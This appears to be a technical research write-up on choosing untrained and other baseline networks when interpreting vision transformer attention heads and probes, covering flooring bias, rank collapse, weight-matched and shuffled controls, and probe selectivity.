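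$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(1, e^D)\bigr] = \tfrac12 + e^{\sigma^2/2}\,\Phi(\sigma),$$

which comes to 1.15 for $\sigma = 0.31$. The comparisons in which the head favours the rotated patch all count as 1, while the others count in full. A head whose preference varied from image to image with no overall direction would still score 1.15, and more images would only make that figure more precise. With the wider weights, where $\sigma = 1$, the same head would score 1.89.

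If the researchers average first and apply the floor once at the end, the bias is smaller and of a different kind. For a head with no preference, the average attention for aligned patches divided by the average for rotated ones is close to 1. Some random heads will have ratios above 1 and some below, and the floor hides those below. The untrained layer then appears to contain only heads that favour contours, even though about half lean the other way. Averaging the ratios before applying the floor would give an intermediate value of about 1.05, because a log-normal variable centred on 1 has a mean above 1.

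The paper describes averaging over all the border patches of an image before it describes the division and the floor, which suggests that at least some averaging comes first, but it does not specify when the averaging over images happens. The scores of the 12 untrained layer-0 heads would help settle this. If all of them are above 1, that suggests the floor was applied to each image. A floor applied at the end should leave about half of them at exactly 1.

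A random head's matrix is fixed, so similar pairs of patches shift its score in similar directions. How much of the head's preference remains after averaging therefore depends on how varied the images are. In images of blobs in two flat colours, border patches can vary in only a few ways, so some of the preference should remain even over many images. Averaging over a varied collection of photographs should cancel more of it.

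The stricter control for photographs, with its choice of two rotations, also lowers the bias. For a patch split down the middle, the comparisons with the two rotations are independent, so a random head responds more strongly to the aligned patch than to both rotations only a quarter of the time. Flooring each image would then give an average of 1.04 instead of 1.15. Untrained scores should therefore be lower on photographs even if the head responds to their pixels as strongly as to the blobs' pixels.

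### Why the deeper untrained layers scored 1

Both untrained networks had scores of 1 in every layer after the first, but the derivation that explains layer 0 seems to apply to those later layers too. The weights in layer 5, for example, are just as random, and the formula for the variance of $D$ holds there with the vectors that enter layer 5 in place of those that enter layer 0. Skip connections carry the embedded pixels upwards, so the aligned and rotated targets still have different vectors.

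The floor alone cannot produce this pattern. About half of the 132 heads in the deeper layers should still score at least slightly above 1 if the floor is applied after averaging, and all of them should if it is applied before. With a floor on each image, a head with no preference scores below 1.05 only if the standard deviation of $D$ is below about 0.12. In the worked example, that requires the cosine similarity between the aligned and rotated vectors to rise from 0.5 to about 0.93.

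A known process pushes vectors together in this way. An untrained head attends almost evenly to all patches, so it passes nearly the same average vector to each of them. The network adds this shared vector to every patch, and the next layer does the same, so the patch vectors become more and more similar. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, all the vectors in a layer are identical.

Noci and colleagues cite an earlier proof that without skip connections, the vectors converge doubly exponentially with depth. Skip connections prevent a complete collapse at any finite depth, but Noci and colleagues proved that the vectors still converge as the network gets deeper, unless each layer's contribution shrinks with the total number of layers. Their proof assumes uniform attention and leaves out normalisation and the non-linear step of the feed-forward network. They also measured the angles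 between vectors in transformers built for German–English translation, and found that deeper networks started out with more closely aligned vectors. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) describes the vectors as nearly identical after 12 layers, the depth of ViT-B/16.

This could explain why the last layers scored 1. It is a poor explanation for layer 1. In the model of Noci and colleagues, each layer doubles the squared length of the part that all patches share, relative to the differences between them. If $\rho_\ell$ is the average cosine similarity of the vectors entering layer $\ell$, then for a long sequence of patches

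$$\frac{1-\rho_\ell}{\rho_\ell} = 2^{-\ell}\,\frac{1-\rho_0}{\rho_0}.$$

The similarity starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.67 at layer 1, 0.80 at layer 2 and 0.89 at layer 3, and it exceeds 0.999 at layer 11. Putting these values into the variance formula, with $s = 0.02$ for the query and key weights and a floor on each image, gives average scores of 1.15 in layer 0, 1.12 in layer 1, 1.09 in layer 2 and 1.06 in layer 3. The scores fade gradually over several layers, whereas Tartaglini and Lepori describe a sudden stop after the first.

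Details of the ViT make a sudden stop even less likely. ViTs normalise the vectors before each attention step, while the original transformer normalised them afterwards. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate that normalising first makes collapse come much later, and Noci and colleagues saw similarity rise more slowly in that case too. Small weights also weaken the shared vector. If $s = 0.02$ throughout and the feed-forward network is left out, the attention in layer 0 would increase the squared length of the shared part by about 31% instead of doubling it, and the expected score in layer 1 would be 1.14. *Transformers Get Stable* also reports that very small initial weights prevent collapse, though for networks that normalise afterwards. It lists dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, as another safeguard, but Hugging Face's default ViT sets dropout to zero.

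Giorlandino and Goldt's predictions closely matched results from a language model, averaged over 10 random initialisations and 10 passages of text. But their analysis starts from nearly unrelated vectors, which limits how well it applies here, because most patches in a blob image may be identical squares of background. Higher starting similarity lowers the layer-1 score only slightly. In the model of Noci and colleagues, an average similarity of 0.9 between patches gives a score of 1.10 rather than 1.12, a difference too small to explain a score of 1.

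Several explanations remain untested:

- The vectors in these particular networks may converge faster than the theory predicts, perhaps because of how the weights were drawn.
- The deeper scores may lie slightly above 1 and look like 1 on a heatmap whose colours have to cover much higher trained scores.
- Averaging over images may cancel more of the preference in deeper layers. A neighbour's vector there contains more of the shared part, which has no fixed relation to the way the target's edge runs.

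One run of the untrained network would distinguish between these explanations. At each layer, a researcher would record the cosine similarity between the target's aligned and rotated vectors, and the ratio for each image before applying any floor or averaging. A jump in similarity to 0.93 or more at layer 1 would support convergence. If the similarity stayed near 0.6 and the single-image ratios still varied by about 30%, the scores of 1 would have to come from averaging or from the precision of the heatmap.

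In the model of Noci and colleagues, the shared vector grows while the differences between patches remain. A head's attention ratio shrinks because normalisation scales down the whole vector, including those differences. A trained probe can subtract the shared part and scale the differences back up, so it could still read the arrangement of pixels from layer 5 of an untrained network in which every head scores 1.

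## Which untrained network to compare with

"Untrained" can describe several networks, and they can score differently on the same test. The continuity score of a random head depends on the size of its weights, so two researchers who draw those weights by different rules could reach opposite conclusions about the same trained head. Comparison networks also differ in how much of the original training they retain.

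### Seven comparison networks

The simplest choice is an untrained network with the same architecture as the trained one and new weights drawn from the original initialiser, the rule that set the trained network's weights before training.

Training can also change how large the weights are, and reinitializing the network undoes that change too. To preserve their size, a researcher can replace each trained matrix with Gaussian random numbers that have the same mean and variance. Shuffling the trained weights instead preserves every value, including rare extreme ones, and removes only their arrangement. In a ViT, it is best to shuffle within one matrix at a time, because shuffling across a whole layer would mix query weights with feed-forward weights, which may differ in size.

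Other comparison networks keep part of the learning. A researcher can keep the trained embeddings and randomise everything after them, or re-initialise only one layer of a trained network. Another option is a partly trained checkpoint, a copy that the developers saved during training. A network can also be fully trained on mismatched targets, such as photographs paired with the labels of other photographs.

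| Comparison network | What it keeps | What it removes | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw from the original initialiser | Architecture and starting distribution of weights | All effects of training, including changes in weight size | Did training produce the score? |
| Gaussian weights matched to each trained matrix | Mean and variance of each matrix | Arrangement of the weights and the shape of their distribution | Could weights of this size produce the score by themselves? |
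| Shuffled trained weights | Every trained value | Arrangement | Does the arrangement matter? |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | Patch embedding and position vectors | Learned attention and feed-forward weights | Are trained inputs enough for the score? |
| One layer re-initialised | All other layers | Learning in that layer | Does the score depend on what that layer learned? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Learning up to a given step | Later learning | When did the score appear? |
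| Training on mismatched targets | Images, amount of training and overall statistics of the targets | The link between each image and its target | Does the score depend on learning the right target for each image? |

Comparing contour heads with a fresh draw tests whether training produced their high scores, but not whether it did so by arranging the weights or merely by enlarging them. $D$ is the difference between a head's scores for the aligned and the rotated patch, and its standard deviation grows with the product of the spreads of the query and key weights. If training only doubled both spreads, from 0.02 to 0.04, the standard deviation of $D$ for a patch that is half white and half mid-grey would rise from 0.31 to 1.23. With a floor on each image, the average score would rise from 1.15 to 2.4. The head would easily beat a fresh draw without having learned anything about contours. A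 baseline with matched variance would also score 2.4, showing that larger weights alone could explain the head's score.

In a ViT head, shuffled weights and matched Gaussian weights should give almost the same continuity scores. Each entry of a query or key is a sum of 768 weighted inputs, which is close to normally distributed whatever the distribution of the weights, unless a few extreme weights dominate. A clear difference between the two baselines would therefore be a sign of such weights.

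For layer 0, the most informative comparison may be random heads on top of the trained embeddings. A trained patch embedding could push the aligned and rotated versions of a patch further apart than a random one does. If training lowered their cosine similarity from 0.5 to 0, the score of a random head with small weights would rise from 1.15 to 1.23. If a trained layer-0 head scores above the random heads on the same embeddings, the excess has to come from its own queries and keys.

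### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of random network in one experiment. They used sparse autoencoders to study language models, whose inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of image patches. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large set of directions, using only a few for each vector. Researchers hope that each direction, called a latent, corresponds to one concept.

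The models came from the Pythia family and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Heap and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on individual layers, each with 100 million tokens of text. An autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the model's vector had entries and used 32 of them at a time. They did this for five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the step-0 model, with the starting weights that Pythia's developers had published;
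- a model with Gaussian weights throughout, matched to the mean and variance of each trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained input and output embeddings kept;
- a control, which was the trained model with a new random vector in place of every token, so that the same word had a different vector each time it occurred.

They then automatically scored 100 random latents from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of what each latent responded to, based on text that activated it. Given only this explanation, the model then judged whether marked tokens in other examples activated the latent. A high AUC means that the explanation predicts well when the latent activates.

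In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Randomised versions of the smaller models scored worse relative to the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control in how well the autoencoder rebuilt their vectors. Training the autoencoders on more text, a billion tokens, gave similar results in the models that Heap and colleagues retested.

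A latent in layer 12 of the step-0 model shows how a random model can score so well. It responded to the word "trainers" in passages about tennis lessons, medical simulators and running shoes. An explanation that mentions the word accurately predicts when this latent activates, but the latent detects only which token is present. The control scored near chance because its tokens had no fixed vectors, so its latents could not detect particular tokens.

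Random weights preserve token identity for much the same reason that a random patch embedding preserves pixel distances. If an input vector is a weighted sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$. The directions change, but the active coefficients stay the same, and an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also saw signs in small artificial examples that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they are. They left open which effect matters more in language models.

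The trained and randomised models did differ in how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. This spread grew with depth in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract things, but stayed low in the randomised versions. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their explanations. The study therefore shows a weakness of the automated score, but it doesn't show or claim that autoencoders find nothing beyond token identity in trained models.

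The randomised models with matched variance resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did, especially in the total size of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because weight sizes can change greatly during training. A researcher who had used only the step-0 weights would have seen a larger gap and could have attributed all of it to learned structure. The precision of these comparisons is less clear for the large models, since the reported uncertainty comes from five random seeds on the 70-million-parameter model.

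Another option is to randomise the measuring tool. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports on autoencoders with one part frozen at random values, attached to trained Gemma and Llama models. The random directions were either uniform or matched to the covariance of the model's real activations, and the main experiments used whichever kind did better for each frozen design. Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better in only 21 of 30 on a probing test and 20 of 30 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. With three seeds per condition, the tests may have missed some real differences. Using the strongest random baseline is good practice, because a win over a weak one may only reflect poorly chosen random values.

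### Shuffled weights and the visual cortex

Researchers were comparing shuffled with random weights well before vision transformers existed. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, asked whether AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, responds to textures as the macaque visual cortex does. Cells in the second visual area, V2, respond more strongly to natural-looking textures than to noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail. Cells in the first area, V1, hardly distinguish them. For a cell or network unit with response $r_{na}$ to a texture and $r_{no}$ to the noise, they calculated the index

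$$M = \frac{r_{na} - r_{no}}{r_{na} + r_{no}}.$$

The trained network showed the same pattern, with an average index of −0.04 in its first layer and 0.18 in its second. When both layers had random weights, the averages were −0.02 and 0.01.

Laskar and colleagues then selected the 103 network units that best matched recordings from 103 V2 cells and tested the match on images left out of the selection. When they selected units one at a time, the error was 0.22 for the trained second layer and 0.52 for the second layer of a network whose first two layers had random weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Shuffling the trained weights within each filter gave a slightly lower error than drawing them at random, but the fit was still poor. Adding more random layers did not improve the fit.

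They suggest that the shuffled network did slightly better because its weights came from the trained distribution. This is plausible, but the comparison changed several things at once. The two sets of weights could differ in overall size, distribution shape and variation between filters. Overall size is the least likely explanation because $M$ is a ratio, so a uniform change in the responses mostly cancels out. Testing a third network with Gaussian weights matched to each filter's mean and variance would have shown whether those statistics were enough to explain the difference.

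The trained first layer had an error of 0.63, worse than two random layers. The architecture alone therefore accounts for a little of the match with V2. An untrained deeper layer can model a property better than a trained shallow one, so a baseline should come from the same layer as the trained score.

### Randomising part of a trained network

Laskar and colleagues also kept AlexNet's trained first layer and randomised only the second. The fit to V2 came much closer to that of the fully trained network, though it was still significantly worse. Trained features from an earlier layer can evidently improve the fit of a later layer with random weights. In a ViT, the same design would help show which layers' training contributes to a contour head in layer 1 or 2. If a random head in layer 1 scored highly on top of a trained layer 0, its score would be partly due to layer 0 and the trained embeddings.

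One can also replace an earlier or middle layer and leave everything above it trained. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) distinguishes two versions of this experiment. Re-initialisation returns a layer to the exact weights it had before training or at a saved checkpoint. Re-randomisation gives the layer new random weights. In both, the researcher tests the network without further training. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) recounts the main finding that, in convolutional networks that classify objects, later layers changed a lot during training, yet returning them to early checkpoints or even to their starting weights did little harm to performance.

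A large change in a layer's weights is thus poor evidence that the layer has learned something the network needs. It also matters whether the layer is reset to its original starting weights or to a new random draw, because the other layers developed alongside the original weights and may still rely on properties that a new draw would not preserve.

For contour heads, a researcher could re-randomise layer 0 and score the trained heads in layers 1 and 2. Unchanged scores would be strong evidence that those heads do not depend on anything layer 0 learned. Lower scores would be harder to interpret, because the later layers would also receive inputs unlike those in training. The skip connections should limit this mismatch, because the embedded patches still reach layer 1 when layer 0 adds only a small random vector to them.

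Checkpoints can show whether contour heads appear before or after the network becomes good at its task. But a checkpoint is a poor substitute for an untrained network, because even an early one has already learned from images. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) suggests another comparison. It trained a ViT-B/16 first on abstract data generated by simple procedures, with no visual content, and then on photographs. Stopping after the first stage would give a network with trained weights that had never been trained on images. If that network had contour heads, they could not be attributed to learning from images.

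### Training on mismatched targets

A network trained on the wrong targets goes through the same training process as the network under study, so it controls for effects of training that don't depend on having the right targets. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, used one to test whether a ViT-B/16 could learn to attend to images as people do. He started with a network trained on ImageNet and adjusted only its attention weights, about a third of all parameters, to bring its attention closer to maps of where people had looked in photographs. The maps came from mouse-based recordings, which approximate eye movements. He trained a second copy the same way, but shuffled the maps so that each photograph was paired with the map for a different one.

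A network trained on shuffled maps gets as much training as one trained on the correct maps, and it can learn whatever the maps have in common equally well. For example, it can learn that people tend to look near the centre of a picture. Shuffling destroys the information about where people looked in a particular image.

The correctly trained network matched human attention better than both the original and the shuffled control on all five measures. Knights also tested three biases, and the control moved towards the human value on each of them:

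| Measure | Original | Shuffled maps | Correct maps | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attention to living things | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Extra attention to small objects | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Change in the spread of attention (bits) | 0 | −0.012 | −0.043 | −0.43 |

Knights describes the control's shifts as marginal. They are small in absolute terms but large compared with the effect of the correct maps. The control produced about half the total gain in attention to living things, about 40% of the shift towards small objects and 28% of the change in spread. Anyone comparing only with the original network would have attributed all of these changes to the content of the human maps. The small-object result is still the most persuasive, because the preference changed from large objects to small ones only with the correct maps. The exact proportions are uncertain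 because they come from one shuffled network with one random seed.

The same design could test what produces contour heads. For an ImageNet classifier, a researcher would shuffle the labels among the photographs and train from scratch. If contour heads still appeared, that would show they can develop without correct information about objects, perhaps because edges help to tell one photograph from another. MAE and DINO have no labels to shuffle. MAE could instead be trained to fill in hidden patches with patches from a different photograph, although it might then learn little beyond the average patch.

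### Untrained networks with built-in structure

A fresh draw usually has independent random weights, but some initialisers build in a pattern. Trockman and Kolter turned the positive diagonal they had found in trained heads into a rule for starting weights, which they call mimetic initialisation. They set

$$W_Q^\top W_K \approx \alpha Z + \beta I,$$

where $Z$ is random, $I$ is the identity matrix and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.7. If the contents of different patches are unrelated, the comparisons between patches average $\beta(dI + PP^\top)$, in which $d$ is now the width of the network and $P$ holds the position vectors. Trockman and Kolter used position vectors made of sine and cosine waves, so that nearby places have similar vectors. Each untrained head therefore attends mainly to its own patch and its neighbours. The resulting attention maps looked somewhat like those of a ViT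 trained on ImageNet, although the network had seen no images.

In real photographs, neighbouring patches often resemble each other, and an untrained head with diagonal strength $\beta$ would then favour the aligned patch on average, just as a trained head with a positive diagonal could. Its average score difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{\beta\, h_i^\top (h_T - h_T')}{\sqrt{64}}.$$

Suppose that a straight edge between white and mid-grey runs through two neighbouring patches, so that the aligned target looks exactly like its neighbour and the rotated target has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with it. In ViT-B/16, the average log of the attention ratio is $\beta \times 768 \times 0.5 / 8$, or $48\beta$. A diagonal of $\beta = 0.02$ would make the typical attention ratio 2.6, and Trockman and Kolter's diagonal is 35 times as large. An untrained network of this kind could therefore have many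 apparent continuity heads in layer 0, and averaging over repeated draws would not remove them.

Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers*, built a different pattern into the attention. Each head starts by reading from a patch at one fixed offset, such as the patch immediately to the left. They fit the query and key weights to this pattern in a few seconds, without images. In one experiment they froze the attention weights at their starting values and trained the rest of a ViT to classify small photographs. The ViT reached 77.8% accuracy with this pattern, 61.8% with ordinary random attention and 61.2% with mimetic attention. Their pattern did not depend on the image in this experiment, so the result shows how useful a fixed spatial arrangement can be.

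Zheng and colleagues also describe ordinary random attention as a random permutation, in which each patch attends to one arbitrary other patch. A network with a weight spread of 0.02 has nearly uniform attention instead, probably because its weights are smaller. If the spread were 0.1, the attention scores would vary 25 times as much, and most patches would give nearly all their attention to one or two others. Random weights can produce both patterns, so readers need to know the weight spread, which a paper omits if it reports only "random initialisation".

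Even the default initialization can vary. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) reports initializing one network from PyTorch's standard uniform distribution instead of the usual truncated normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the most extreme case, the starting weights are already trained. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) includes experiments with weight selection, which initializes a small ViT with weights from a larger, trained one. Such a network at step 0 would not be an untrained baseline in any useful sense.

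The main baseline should be initialized by the same rule as the trained network. With any other rule, we would either attribute to training some structure that the developers put in by hand, or overlook structure that training had to create. A mimetically initialized network can still serve as a second, much harder baseline for a ViT that started from ordinary random weights. A trained head that beats this baseline does more than match similar patches, at least at the diagonal strength tested.

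### Matching the details

Small implementation mismatches can create large differences. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares a simple autoencoder with a more elaborate one that should behave the same way. At first, the variance they explained differed by 51 standard deviations. After the researchers matched five implementation details, the last being the distribution of the starting weights, the difference fell to 0.3 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 seeds per version.

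Patch size is the most obvious detail to match in a ViT, and neither of Tartaglini and Lepori's untrained networks has the 14-pixel patches of DINOv2. The table shows what changes with patch size for images 224 pixels wide and vectors of length 768. The last two columns are for a straight white line, 6 pixels thick, on a black background. Both use a weight spread of 0.02 and a floor on each image.

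| Patch side | Pixel values per patch | Patches per image | Even share of attention | Pixels changed by a quarter turn | Average untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 588 | 256 | 0.004 | 49% | 1.23 |
| 16 | 768 | 196 | 0.005 | 47% | 1.22 |
| 32 | 3,072 | 49 | 0.020 | 30% | 1.17 |

The 14- and 16-pixel networks should score almost the same on this test, so a 16-pixel baseline for DINOv2 may do little harm there. The 32-pixel network differs more. An outline also crosses only about half as many 32-pixel patches as 16-pixel ones, so each head's score averages fewer comparisons and is noisier.

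The number of pixel values in a patch matters more for probes than for heads. A random embedding of a 14- or 16-pixel patch has at least as many outputs as inputs, so it almost never maps two different patches to the same vector, and a linear probe could in principle recover every pixel. This would be difficult in practice for a 16-pixel embedding, because it shrinks some combinations of pixels so much. A 32-pixel embedding maps 3,072 values to 768, so a patch can change in 2,304 independent directions without changing the vector. In a random embedding the discarded directions are arbitrary, while training can determine which ones are kept. Comparing a 32-pixel network with a 16-pixel baseline would therefore give the baseline's probe pixel information that no 32-pixel network has, and would hide the effect of training on which information is kept.

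The type of position encoding affects how much of each input vector comes from position and how much from pixels. Learned position vectors start out much smaller than the embedded pixels, whose entries are about 0.55. Fixed sine and cosine waves have a typical size of 0.71 from the start, so position would make up more than half of the squared length of each vector entering layer 0. Because the aligned and rotated targets share the same position, this makes their vectors more alike, and would lower the untrained score for the half-white, half-grey patch from 1.15 to 1.09. If the trained model uses fixed waves and the baseline uses learned positions, the baseline's pixel effect will be too strong.

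Whether a network normalises its vectors before or after each step affects its deeper layers. According to *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), a standard ViT normalises before both the attention and feed-forward steps. In Giorlandino and Goldt's theory, this order delays convergence. An untrained network that normalised after each step could score 1 in its later layers simply because its vectors had converged sooner.

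The number of heads matters when a researcher looks for the best one. In a single comparison with a standard deviation of 0.31, the best of 12 random heads typically favours the aligned patch by a factor of about 1.65, and the best of 3 by only 1.3. Width also matters. Normalised vectors in ViT-Tiny have 192 entries instead of 768, so the same weight spread gives $D$ a standard deviation of 0.08. A smaller untrained ViT takes less compute, but using it as the baseline would make a trained base-size model look better than it is.

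Finally, both networks need the same images, prepared in the same way. Knights resized each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped the central 224 by 224 and rescaled the colours by subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 0.5. This gives the colour scale used in the worked examples, where mid-grey is 0. Without the rescaling, mid-grey would be 0.5, and the cosine similarity between the two versions of the half-white, half-grey patch would be 0.9 instead of 0.5. The untrained score would drop from 1.15 to 1.06. The rest of the analysis should also match. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, used the same steps to extract features from their untrained networks as from the trained versions.

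Researchers should also check that the random network is random, because model-loading software can restore trained weights without warning. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports such a check for REVE, a network that analyses electrical recordings of the brain. The researchers built a new random copy for each of three seeds and confirmed that every array of weights they audited differed from the trained one. On one collection of recordings, the random copies had AUCs of 0.687 to 0.696, compared with 0.793 for the trained network. For a second network, BIOT, the trained version scored 0.836 on another task and a single random copy scored 0.835. Without a check, a result that close could also mean that the "random" copy had loaded the trained weights.

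## What a gain over raw pixels or an untrained network shows

When a trained network scores higher than a well-matched untrained one, researchers may conclude that its vectors contain information about some property, that the information is easy to read out, or that training produced the score. These claims need different evidence. Almost any network contains the information, even one with random weights, and how easy the information is to read out depends on the probe as well as the network. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether training produced the score, but it does not show what the network learned.

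### Information and ease of readout

By the data processing inequality, no layer holds more information about a scene than the pixels do. If $X$ is the image, $T$ a property of the scene and $R_\ell$ the full set of vectors at layer $\ell$, then

$$I(T;R_\ell) \le I(T;X).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took this argument further for BERT, a language model that gives each word a vector reflecting the rest of its sentence. There are countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, so two sentences almost never get exactly the same vectors, and someone could in principle recover a sentence from its vectors. The inequality then becomes an equality, so a researcher knows before fitting any probe that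 BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

The same reasoning applies to an untrained ViT. There are finitely many digital images of a given size, so random weights almost certainly give each image a different set of vectors. In exact arithmetic this is true even of ViT-B/32, which reduces the 3,072 values of a patch to 768 numbers, because the outputs for two patches can differ only in the hundredth decimal place, though no real probe could use such a difference. Mutual information is therefore a poor way to compare trained and untrained networks, since both can match the raw pixels on that measure.

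A probe's accuracy measures something narrower. If $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average error of a probe $q$, measured as cross-entropy, then

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available, however complex. But a gain appears because real probes are limited. With a perfect probe and unlimited data, the trained network, the untrained network and the pixels could all reach the same score.

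Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with fastText vectors, which depend only on the word and ignore its sentence. One can recover the word from BERT's vector, so the true gain from using BERT cannot be negative. But when they probed for parts of speech in eleven languages, BERT did better in only five, and in Turkish its estimated gain was −4.2%. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of fitting the probes with finite data, and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

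The inequality applies to a whole layer, but a two-patch probe reads only 2of the layer's 197 vectors. At the input to layer 0, those two vectors contain the pixels and positions of their patches. In later layers, attention has added information from elsewhere in the image, so the vectors can hold more information about the object than the two patches did. A gain over the pair's raw pixels may therefore come from context added by attention rather than from a more convenient encoding of the same information. Giving the pixel probe the surrounding patches as well would help distinguish these explanations.

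Ease of readout also needs a standard, and one reasonable choice is what the next layer can compute. A head in ViT-B/16 compares two patches through a matrix of rank 64, so a two-patch probe with the same rank limit tests roughly what a single head could use. Another choice is the number of labelled examples the probe needs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, report that Zhang and Bowman found untrained language networks nearly matched trained ones at part-of-speech tagging, but fell clearly behind when the probe had less training data. Belinkov describes a third approach, from Voita and Titov, which measures the length of the shortest code that can transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This length reflects the probe's complexity as well as its accuracy.

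Plotting each network's accuracy against the number of training images would be more informative than reporting one score. Two networks that both reach 90% with 10,000 images could have very different accuracies with 100.

### From random vectors to a trained network

Raw pixels and untrained networks are two of several possible comparators. Arranged from least to most processing, they help locate where a score arises.

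| Comparator | What it adds to the row above | Likely source of an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, drawn afresh for every patch | Nothing from the image | An error in the analysis, if the score beats the trivial baseline |
| Raw pixels and positions | The content and place of each patch | Colour, brightness, arrangement of pixels, nearness |
| Patch embedding | One linear map | Emphasis on some pixel patterns over others |
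| Untrained network, same layer | Attention and feed-forward steps with random weights | The architecture |
| Trained network, same layer | Fitted weights | Training, including changes in weight size |

Each patch in each image needs its own newly drawn random vector. If a researcher draws one vector for each grid position and reuses it across images, a probe can learn which positions tend to belong together, and the comparator then measures how close patches are to each other.

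The step from raw pixels to the patch embedding works differently for probes and heads. For two patches with pixel rows $x_1$ and $x_2$, a two-patch probe with matrix $M$ on the embedded patches computes

$$(x_1E)\,M\,(x_2E)^\top = x_1\,(E M E^\top)\,x_2^\top.$$

This is also a two-patch probe on the raw pixels, with the matrix $EME^\top$. Leaving positions aside, a probe on patch embeddings, trained or random, can therefore express only what a probe on the pixels can. In ViT-B/16, where $E$ is square and almost certainly invertible, the two probes can express the same things, so any difference between their scores must come from positions, a limit on the probe or imperfect fitting. If both baselines include positions, a probe on the trained network can express something new only after layer 0 has processed the patches.

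A head score has no fitted matrix to compensate for the embedding, so the embedding can change the score. For a raw-pixel comparison, a researcher could build a head that only matches pixels by replacing the trained head's matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ with $\beta I$ and applying it to pixel vectors scaled to the usual length. The strength $\beta$ should make attention about as concentrated as in the trained head, because a larger $\beta$ exaggerates every difference in attention.

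For layer 0, pixel matching can be a much harder baseline to beat than an untrained network. In the earlier example of an edge between white and mid-grey, an untrained head with a weight spread of 0.02 has an average floored ratio of 1.15. A pixel-matching head with $\beta = 0.02$ has a ratio of 2.6, because the aligned patch looks exactly like its neighbour. A trained head with a ratio of 2 would be well above the untrained average but below pixel matching. Training may have produced that ratio, but it would not be evidence that the head represents a contour.

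A score can be higher than the raw-pixel score but no higher than an untrained network's, in which case the gain over pixels comes from the architecture. Researchers therefore need to compare against raw pixels to test whether the signal goes beyond pixel matching, and against an untrained network to test whether training produced it.

Probes need to be tuned separately for each comparator. Patch vectors in an untrained network can become so similar with depth that they differ only slightly from their mean. A probe with settings chosen for a trained network may then fit them poorly, and the gap in probe performance between the two networks would overstate the effect of training. Subtracting the mean vector and rescaling each entry before fitting would remove much of this problem.

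### Control tasks

An untrained network tests what a probe can achieve without learned features, but it does not directly test how much the probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to test that, keeping the trained network and replacing the labels.

In their part-of-speech experiment, each distinct word got a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Dog" might always be a preposition. Because the tags have no linguistic basis, a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define

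$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Tartaglini and Lepori use the same word for a difference between two ablation effects, which is a separate quantity.

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the control task. The larger probe was barely better at predicting real tags but much better at memorising random ones, so selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 4.5 points instead of 26.0.

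Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The table shows its results beside those for ELMo's second layer, again with a linear probe. The other two rows come from *Probing via Prompting* (2022), in which Li, Cotterell and Sachan ran the same kind of test on GPT-2, a transformer language model. Selectivity is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

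| Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-2, trained | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| GPT-2, random weights | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

Hewitt and Liang argue that ELMo's second layer learned something useful about parts of speech, even though it beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points on real tags. A probe memorises random tags much better on the untrained network than on ELMo's second layer, which suggests that it relies more on recognising individual words when it uses the untrained network. To reach a similar accuracy on real tags with ELMo's second layer, the probe has to use something else that the layer provides.

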